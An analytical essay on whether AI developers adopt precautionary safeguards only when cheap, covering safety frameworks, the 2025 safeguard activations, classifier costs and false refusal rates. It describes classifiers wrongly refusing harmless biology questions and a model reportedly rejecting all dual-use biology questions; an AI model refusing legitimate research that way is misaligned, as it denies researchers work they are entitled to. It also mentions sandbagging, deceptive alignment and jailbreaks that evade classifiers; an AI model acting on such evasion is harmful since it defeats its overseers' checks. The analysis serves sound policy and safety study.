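# Whether precautionary AI safeguards are adopted only when they are cheap

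## What it means to act before a danger is confirmed

Precautionary AI safeguards are measures that a company applies to an AI model because its tests cannot rule out that the model is dangerous, although the company has not established that it is. Leading AI developers took such measures in 2025. They may have done so out of caution, or because the measures cost them little. In the second case, the same evidence would not have led them to stop a training run or keep a model off the market. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the tests could establish and how much each available measure costs.

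### Frameworks, thresholds and ambiguous evidence

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards apply once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's survey of these frameworks, reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

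Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what 2021 tools offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering of a threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, while its requirements for a Critical model begin during development. Anthropic's comparable threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a background such as an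 undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of deployment and security safeguards.

These thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help. Developers cannot ethically test this directly, so they use substitutes. According to METR, Anthropic ran trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that measured how much it helped novices, tested it on steps in acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A high score on such tests does not prove danger, because a person who has read the right answer may still fail in the laboratory.

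A low score does not prove that a model is safe. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may still be able to fulfil them, and someone may later find a prompt that gets round the refusal. Further training, web search or better instructions can also raise a model's performance after testing. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also accounts for the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in tests than in real use.

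Tests often produce ambiguous evidence, which neither shows that a model has crossed a threshold nor rules it out. The developer's response then depends on where it has placed the burden of proof. Under the framework Anthropic had in force in 2025, tests had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold for the company to be confident in the lower level of safeguards. Under Amazon's framework, which METR also quotes, the company applies the safeguards once tests demonstrate that a model has crossed the threshold. The same ambiguous results could therefore require Anthropic to act but not Amazon. A precautionary activation means applying a threshold's safeguards without having established that the model has crossed it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported ambiguous evidence of this kind, saying that it could not rule out Critical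 cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

### The responses and what they cost

A developer that acts before a danger is confirmed has roughly six options, and filtering conversations is usually the cheapest. A classifier, a smaller model or component, reads prompts and answers and blocks those that match a forbidden use. It uses computing power on every exchange and produces false refusals, blocking some harmless requests. Making the filter stricter reduces the number of forbidden requests it misses but increases false refusals. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test; a stricter limit would probably turn away more chemists with harmless questions. For a related system, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*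 (2026) that monitoring its models during internal training and testing takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run them, though the share varies a good deal from task to task.

The developer also verifies who its users are, watches for suspicious patterns and closes accounts. This takes staff time and drives away customers who cannot or will not identify themselves. Vetting can offset some of that loss, however. Anthropic's framework allows the company to offer vetted users a version with weaker safeguards, so a legitimate laboratory whose questions would trip the filter can remain a customer.

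Neither measure helps much if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned, because the thief can then run the model without the filter. When Stability AI introduced its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, it at first offered the model only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Securing weights takes staff time and slows research. Anthropic expected to assign 5–10% of its employees to security and related work under ASL-3. The stricter measures in METR's survey include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and researchers have to work within those limits every day. OpenAI's security work in the summer of 2026 aimed mainly at containing its own models, but it imposed the same type of burden, and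 OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A company that restricts access begins to give up sales. It offers the model, or its most dangerous functions, only to selected customers, and rivals can serve everyone else. Microsoft's framework provides for a mild form, in which defined groups of trusted users receive a model before the public does. A company may lose little if the customers it selects are those who would have paid most, or if it lacks the computing power to serve more.

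A company that withholds a model has already paid to train it and earns nothing from outside customers, although its own staff can still use it. The loss grows with time, since a model is worth most while it is ahead of its competitors. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its safety requirements slow its releases. On paper, Anthropic's 2025 framework went further than delay, since the company would withdraw a model already on sale, or even delete the weights, if it could not reduce the risk any other way.

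The last response is to halt training. A company can stop pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from data, or reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Its computers then sit idle or do less valuable work, and later models may also be delayed. The company's main loss is its position relative to rivals, which keep training. Some dangers leave few alternatives to halting. A thief can steal the weights of an unfinished model, and METR points out that developers can detect and correct some faults only during training, such as a model that merely pretends to share its makers' aims.

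This order is a rule of thumb. Monitoring that uses 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors will, over a year, use as much as about ten weeks of that work, while a training halt may last only two weeks. The burden also falls on different people. A filter partly burdens users, such as a biologist whose question is blocked, while a halt mostly burdens the company and its investors.

### The record before 2025

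Developers were acting on unconfirmed dangers before any of them had a framework. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text fluently, but declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI based its case on uses it could imagine, such as fake news and automated phishing, and conceded in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It released a version 8% the size of the full model, as MIT Technology Review reported, and larger ones in May and August. OpenAI called this a staged release and meant the intervals to give people time to study each version.

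Later research did little to settle whether GPT-2 was dangerous. In August OpenAI cited a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model, cautioning that it could not be aware of every threat.

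The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little money. Researchers usually gave such models away, so OpenAI had few sales to lose. By August, it had also spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2 on their own. But the delay did hurt its reputation. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, the machine-learning educator Jeremy Howard (2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, and some of them claimed that OpenAI only wanted media hype. Either fear of misuse or a desire for attention could explain the February announcement. OpenAI's months of work with outside researchers fit the first motive better but do not rule out the second.

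Anthropic's decision in 2022 was far more expensive. The company, which then had roughly 50 employees, had trained its first Claude that spring. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the investment boom began. TIME wrote in 2024 that holding Claude back had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That figure is a journalist's estimate, and the magazine's owner runs a company that has invested in Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar assessment in an interview that NDTV reported in 2026, calling the choice "very commercially expensive" and saying that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

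Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude is the best early counterexample to the idea that developers take only cheap precautions, though an imperfect one. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and money, but he could hardly have known how large the market would become within months, so the loss in hindsight overstates what he knowingly gave up. His reason also differed from the one behind a capability threshold. He worried that a release would start a race between companies, and he had no test result suggesting that Claude could help build a weapon. The decision also helped Anthropic's reputation, which has commercial value. TIME reported that many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money. Amodei told the magazine that the choice was "not totally clear-cut".

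No safety framework bound OpenAI in 2019 or Anthropic in 2022. The first developer adopted one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first edition of the survey, already reported conditions for halting both deployment and development. In the 2025 edition, METR counted measures against misuse of a released model in all twelve frameworks, weight security in eleven, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Fewer frameworks include the more expensive measures, as one would expect if companies find expensive promises harder to make. But the differences are small, and Magic and NVIDIA do not fit the pattern, since they have conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment.

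The wording of these promises matters more than their number. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. NVIDIA referred only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". A developer can generally avoid the halt by having adequate safeguards ready, and it decides for itself whether they are adequate. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release and may accept the remaining risk. California's Senate Bill 53 adds some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But the developers still write the frameworks, and all twelve allow for revision. Anthropic revised its own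 in February 2026 to weaken its promise to pause.

### Four questions for each decision

The decisions of 2025 and 2026 differ in almost every detail, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

Evidence of a danger varies in strength. It can be a general worry, as with Claude in 2022, a set of tests that fail to rule the danger out, or an incident in which a model has already done harm. An expensive response to weak evidence counts heavily against the claim that developers adopt only cheap safeguards. The same response after an accident counts for less, because the danger is no longer hypothetical.

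The relevant cost of a response is the loss the company could foresee when it decided, which may be much smaller or larger than the actual loss. Costs it passed on to customers should be listed separately.

When a company adopts an expensive safeguard because its own framework requires it, this is evidence of how strong the company's commitments are. It is weaker evidence that the company would have accepted the same expense if it had made no commitment.

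A company may also hold a model back because it lacks the computing power to serve it, because the product is not ready, or because it fears a lawsuit or a regulator. It may want publicity, as critics alleged of OpenAI in 2019. Such motives can coexist with real caution, and outsiders can seldom tell them apart. But if a commercial reason would have been enough on its own, the decision is poor evidence that the company was willing to lose money for safety.

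## The precautionary activations of 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with safeguards designed for a certain level of biological or chemical danger, though none of them had shown that its model had reached that level. Anthropic and OpenAI had spent months preparing those safeguards, and all three models went on sale. That year, developers also had to decide what to do when the safeguards were not ready, when part of a standard was hard to meet, and when the usual safeguards could not work at all.

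### Three releases under doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Some outside testers also told the company that Opus 4 differed in kind from any model they had examined.

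*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, so by then the company had to apply the stronger safeguards. But after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it had already chosen to apply them to its next top model whether or not the tests called for them, partly to have the safeguards ready and partly to start finding their faults. It had described the planned safeguards as early as October 2024.

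The classifiers around Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting techniques that reliably bypass a model's defenses, because someone building a weapon would need the model's help repeatedly over a long period. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. To protect the weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. Employees who wanted access to the weights needed a second person's approval, their computers ran only approved software, and the company began to limit how much data could leave the systems that held the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, stayed under the older safeguards. Anthropic said that it might remove the new protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

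OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses websites and runs programs for the user. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On several tests the agent did no better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. But SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that the agent answered four of ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5.

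OpenAI justified the rating by arguing that its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High and that many small improvements could together push a model over the threshold. The company trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and ran two monitors on all of its traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether an answer could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI also banned offending accounts and was building a program to give vetted researchers a less restricted version. These measures drew on more than a year of work.

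When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length, in almost the same words. Within a month, the precaution had spread from one ChatGPT feature to the company's main model. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High rating without definitive evidence of risk.

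Google DeepMind's case is harder to interpret. In May 2025 Google presented Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 2.5 model that follows several lines of reasoning at once. It said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and would give the model to trusted testers first. Google released Deep Think on August 1 and reported in the model card that the model had reached the early-warning threshold for CBRN weapons. Google sets this threshold below the capability threshold so that it has time to respond. It had not established that Deep Think had reached the capability threshold, but it added safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

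| Model and release date | The developer's doubt | Main safeguards | Effect on the release | Next level up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 22 | Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 | Classifiers for biological weapons; more than 100 security controls | No announced delay | ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet specified |
| ChatGPT agent, July 17 | OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" of High capability | Monitoring of all traffic; account bans | No announced delay | Critical, which would halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards |
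| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 1 | Google had an early warning but no finding that the model had reached the threshold | Additional measures against misuse | Ten weeks after the first presentation, with no promised date | None for CBRN weapons |

Safety may explain only part of the ten weeks that Google took, or none of it. Deep Think uses a lot of computing power, and Google sold it only to subscribers to its $250-a-month plan, so a shortage of capacity could explain part of the wait. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in the spring of 2025 that Anthropic, like Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fallen behind schedule with its largest models, but did not attribute this to safety.

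### What the next level would have required

Anthropic's next threshold for these weapons concerned models that could help governments develop them. A model would reach it if it could raise a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons program. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4, but had not yet set out what that standard would require beyond security strong enough to stop states from stealing the model's weights. It had promised to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. If it had been unable to rule out the higher threshold, it would have had to hold the model back while it wrote the standard.

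Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic committed in 2023 to defining ASL-4, including tests that would give early warning, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic told the publication that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later added that the current one defined the capability thresholds. In its record of changes for March 2025, the company said it had dropped the commitment because capabilities do not fall neatly into levels and the rule added needless complexity. It later wrote that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. That difficulty was real, but it meant that the framework was least specific about its most expensive requirements.

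At OpenAI, experts from Signature Science, a national security company, tried to design new biological threats with an unprotected version of the agent and rated none of their attempts Critical. Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore reported doubt only about the threshold whose safeguards they had ready, not the one whose safeguards would have stopped them. The thresholds may be far enough apart to explain this, since a model that might help an undergraduate can still be of little use to a state laboratory.

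Under Anthropic's framework, doubt about the lower threshold could also become expensive if the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready. The company would first look for an interim measure that gave equal protection, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. For a model already on sale, it would choose the adequate measure that changed least for customers, and would withdraw or delete the model only as a last resort. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic thought the harshest of these steps "should rarely be necessary".

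The framework therefore required no stronger evidence for a halt than for a filter. The same inconclusive test results could lead to either, depending on how far the company had got with its preparations.

### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay

Anthropic came close to an expensive delay in February 2025, when it was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet but its ASL-3 safeguards were still in development. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of the safety team warned Amodei days before the release that, without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create biological weapons. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

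Several of Anthropic's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They began testing the model in a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and offered to finish within 72 hours, without sleep, so that Anthropic could release the model on time. Amodei replied that they would not do a good job that way and told them to test more rigorously. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

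Amodei called the delay "painful", but it cost Anthropic little money. The company's annual revenue run rate reached $2 billion in April, up from $1 billion four months earlier, so a week's revenue in February was between $20 million and $40 million. Customers could still use the older models, so the company lost only the part of that revenue that a newer model would have added.

The risk Amodei accepted matters more than the week itself. If the tests had gone badly, Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or keep it off the market, all while it was raising money. None of this proved necessary, but he took the risk because his colleagues were worried, before anyone had established that the model was dangerous.

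However, the account relies heavily on Amodei, whose company advertised its product as "AI that you can trust". Investors might also have minded a scandal over biological weapons more than a short delay. And the testing led to the least burdensome conclusion for Anthropic, which judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be far enough below the threshold although the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Three months later, with its safeguards ready, the company could not make the same judgment about Opus 4. The newer model's higher scores are enough to explain the difference. But the scores and the state of the safeguards changed together, so outsiders cannot rule out that having the safeguards ready made it easier for Anthropic to admit doubt.

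### The change to insider threats

On May 14, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the group of people that ASL-3 security had to protect the weights from. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state, as well as any employee who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against employees without such access. Its version history described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

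Anthropic gave reasons for each threshold that required this level of security. For biological weapons, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It thought employees added little to this risk because relatively few of them could steal the weights. The same security standard applied to models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic was mainly concerned about sabotage of the company from within, which a model might carry out without anyone stealing it.

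The biological argument is incomplete because a single thief can publish the weights, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model. Criminal hackers, whom ASL-3 still had to protect against, can also take over the account of an employee with access. In Anthropic's favor, its rule that a second person must approve access to the weights restrains the employees it had just excluded from the standard's scope.

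Complete protection against people who handle the weights in their daily work would be expensive, because someone would have to check the code and commands they run. The timing therefore raises the suspicion that Anthropic's measures did not meet the old wording, or that the company was unsure whether they did. Anthropic did not say so, and it may always have meant the old wording more narrowly than it read. But if the measures did fall short, the framework called for interim protections or restrictions, and rewriting a footnote was far cheaper. This is the most direct evidence in the 2025 activations of cost shaping a safeguard, though the change affected one part of the security standard and Anthropic put the rest into effect. Even after the rewording, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* prompted a dispute over whether "insiders" includes staff at cloud companies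 such as Amazon and Google.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

Filters, account bans and vetting all require the developer to control the machines a model runs on. OpenAI could not rely on any of them for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download, run and retrain. On July 11, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release, planned for the following week, to allow more safety tests. He wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" and gave no new date. OpenAI released the models on August 5, about three weeks late.

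The delay cost OpenAI little revenue, because it was giving the models away. Safety may not have been its only reason. Altman had already postponed the release once, in June, because of an unexpected research result. On the day of the July announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight competitor, which gave OpenAI a motive to keep improving its own models.

OpenAI did use the time for an unusually demanding test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss as a skilled attacker might, to make it as dangerous as they could. They removed its tendency to refuse and trained it further in two areas. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks involved in creating a threat and let the model search the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve hacking challenges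 by writing and running code. They then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3 and with other developers' open-weight models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High in both fields. It was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High, and the results contributed to its decision to release the models.

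A High rating would have left OpenAI with few options. It had already filtered some harmful material out of the training data, a safeguard that remains after a model is downloaded, but it could not have added the monitors it had put around ChatGPT agent. Anthropic had acknowledged the same problem in its own framework, where it wrote that a model with public weights might never pass the ASL-3 tests because users could probably train the safeguards away. The remaining precaution for gpt-oss would have been to withhold the model.

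This could have affected the verdict by influencing what OpenAI compared gpt-oss with. On July 17, OpenAI described its previous models, presumably including o3, as "already on the cusp" of High, and used this as a reason to treat ChatGPT agent as High. Less than three weeks later, it used o3 as an example of a model below High, and treated gpt-oss's falling short of o3 as a reason for release. OpenAI thus treated closeness to the threshold as a reason for caution with ChatGPT agent, for which it had monitors to switch on, but as reassurance with gpt-oss, for which it had none. Comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models also made release easier, since this measured how much danger OpenAI would add rather than how dangerous the model was.

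There is a good case that the verdict was sound anyway. ChatGPT agent had improved on o3 in some respects, while gpt-oss was weaker than o3 even after OpenAI had trained it specifically for harmful tasks, with experts doing their best to make it dangerous. That was a harsher test than ChatGPT agent had faced. But the results did not force OpenAI to choose between caution and release. If the retrained gpt-oss had matched ChatGPT agent, the company would have had to either withhold the model or demand firmer evidence of danger than it had required in July.

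## What those safeguards cost to run

The overhead of Anthropic's classifiers is the easiest to quantify among the safeguards that developers switched on in 2025. The company published an estimate of how much computing power they use and a measurement of how many requests they block. It released much less about the cost of protecting its models' weights.

### How the classifiers work

The classifiers around Claude Opus 4 are themselves language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains them. The researchers write a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid acquiring restricted chemicals but allow explaining high-school chemistry. A version of Claude without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category.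 The researchers translate and rephrase these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize the same content in many forms. They also add harmless conversations to teach it not to block too much.

The 2025 system used an input classifier to check the user's prompt and an output classifier to check the model's answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a set limit. Users could still watch an answer appear word by word instead of waiting for a check at the end.

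Anthropic tuned its first prototype for maximum strength and invited outsiders to attack it. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a way to make it answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so the company could not have sold it.

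For the next version, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and wrote many more rules about permitted content. They then chose the limits that caught the most attacks while keeping false refusals on test conversations below a fixed ceiling. The new classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The system blocked 95% of automated jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

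The 23.7% overhead is an estimate based on Anthropic's list prices rather than a measurement of computer use. The researchers calculated what the classifiers would cost at those prices on 1,000 real exchanges. Prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so almost all of the classifiers' work is reading prompts. The overhead therefore depends mainly on how much lower the price of reading a token is for the small classifier model than for the large model it guards. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

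### How the cost fell

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a redesign that greatly reduced the computing power the system needed, though its first step increased it. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden request among harmless material, or to have the model disguise its answer, so that neither the classifier reading the prompt nor the one reading the answer could recognize the content. The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This halved the rate at which testers found serious flaws, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. But the system needed 50% more computing power, because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers as well, which a smaller model had done before.

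The researchers then added a first screen. A classifier about a third the size of the main one reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, roughly 10% of the traffic, to the larger classifier. Only the larger classifier can refuse a request, so the smaller one can be oversensitive without annoying users. This version used 27.8% of the computing power of the original pair. Most of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, which by themselves had cut the computing power needed for the larger classifier to a third, and the screen accounted for the rest.

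The small classifier still had to read everything, and it used about 77% of the system's computing power. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which does not read the text at all. As Claude writes an answer, it computes activations, the internal numbers from which it predicts the next token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

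p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *w* the list of learned weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

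A probe that reacted to every suspicious token would interrupt many harmless answers, so during training the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time. They also gave the most weight to the passages the probe rated most suspicious, which let it learn that the opening of a harmful answer can be harmless. In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku-sized classifier, and their scores are combined in nearly equal parts. The combination performs better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

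| System | Computing power (older system = 100) | Serious flaws per million attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% computing overhead if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4. The savings in computing power are better established than the gains in security. Testers found 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious flaws in the four systems, and Anthropic changed the test questions and rewards during testing. If testers had found one more in the final system, its rate of serious flaws would have been worse than its predecessor's. Still, nothing in the results suggests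 that Anthropic saved computing power by accepting weaker protection.

### The overhead on Claude Opus 4

The 1% figure dates from eight months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. When Opus 4 launched, Anthropic said only that it expected "moderate compute overhead". Outsiders have estimated the overhead at launch from prices, starting from an overhead of about 20% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 cost customers five times as much per token as that model. Assuming Anthropic used classifiers of the same size, the overhead would have been about 4% if Opus 4 also cost five times as much to run, or about 10% if it cost only twice as much to run.

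In January 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that for some models the classifiers made up "close to 5% of total inference costs", meaning the cost of running the finished model. This fits the lower estimate but does not confirm it, because he did not name the models and may have been describing newer classifiers.

But the 1% figure implies a much higher overhead. If the new system adds 1% to the cost of Opus 4 and uses 3.5% of the older system's computing power, the older system would have added about 29%. Because Anthropic rounded the 1%, the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 43%. The estimates may differ because prices are a poor guide to computing power, or because the older system in the comparison, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the tests, differed from the one that first ran on Opus 4. The overhead in May 2025 was most plausibly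 4% to 10%, but it could have been much higher.

### False refusals

Anthropic's new system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, when the company ran it in the background in December 2025 on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the redesign explains little of the drop. The original rate was also measured per conversation rather than per request. In the 2026 comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, because the researchers had set its limits to refuse 0.1% of a public set of conversations. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

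The refusal rate also depends on how much the classifiers cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic covered only biological weapons at first, which probably spared many users a refusal.

The average false refusal rate is a poor guide to how often biologists are wrongly refused. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company retrained a classifier on variations of jailbreaks that testers had found. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false refusal rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more training examples of harmless advanced biology could probably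 reduce the problem.

An average over all traffic can easily hide such a high rate among specialists. If one request in 1,000 were an advanced biology question and the filter wrongly blocked a fifth of them, these refusals would make up only 0.02% of all traffic, less than half of the total that Anthropic reported. The new design may not help specialists much either, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues also found that false refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than in general traffic.

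These refusals cost Anthropic little because few of its customers ask such questions. Researchers can apply for an exemption, but Anthropic manually checks that each applicant's organization is legitimate, protects its systems and has followed Anthropic's rules. An established laboratory can meet these conditions more easily than a student or an independent researcher. Security researchers did not face this problem in May 2025 because the new classifiers did not cover cyberattacks.

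By 2026 the restrictions on biology had become tighter. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reported that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models, rejects all dual-use biology questions, meaning those that could serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that work on vaccines often relies on the same methods as work on dangerous pathogens. If Leong's description is accurate, Anthropic now deliberately blocks help with some legitimate research, and better classifiers would not change that because the refusals are intended.

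### The cost of protecting the weights

The cost of Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures is harder to estimate. The more than 100 controls include limits on outbound traffic, which slow theft because model weights are so large. For example, a thief copying one terabyte of weights at 10 megabytes per second would need about 28 hours. A lower limit would make the theft take longer, giving the company more time to notice and block it. Anthropic said it expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed.

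Anthropic expected to assign 5–10% of its employees to this work, which is the best available indication of the expense. In a company of 1,000 people who cost $500,000 each per year, that would come to $25 million to $50 million, about as much as the classifiers might cost. The headcount and cost per person are only illustrative, and some of those employees would have worked on security even without ASL-3. Anthropic appears to have published neither a dollar total nor a measure of how much the controls slowed its research. The delays could be the larger expense. Each request for a second person's approval takes only minutes, but a researcher may need many of them, and a ban on unapproved software can delay an experiment for days.

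Unlike the classifiers, these controls do not cost more each time a customer uses the model. They also have benefits unrelated to biological weapons. To limit outbound traffic, Anthropic had to find out how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect intruders. The weights are also among the company's most valuable property, since a competitor who stole them could sell the same model without paying to train it. Anthropic would therefore have had good reason to pay for much of this protection even if its models posed no danger.

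### Overhead compared with delay

The alternative to switching on the classifiers was to release the model later. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what a delay would have cost. Big Technology (2025) reported that the company's annual run rate rose from $3 billion in May 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. If inference took half of revenue, or $1.5 billion a year at the May rate, a 4% classifier overhead would cost $60 million a year and a 23.7% overhead about $356 million.

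Over those two months, Anthropic's run rate grew by about $750 million a month. If a late release had left the company one month behind on that growth, its run rate would have been $750 million lower, and it would have lost about $62 million in revenue every month until it caught up. One month of that lost revenue would have been slightly more than the cost of running classifiers for a year at 4%.

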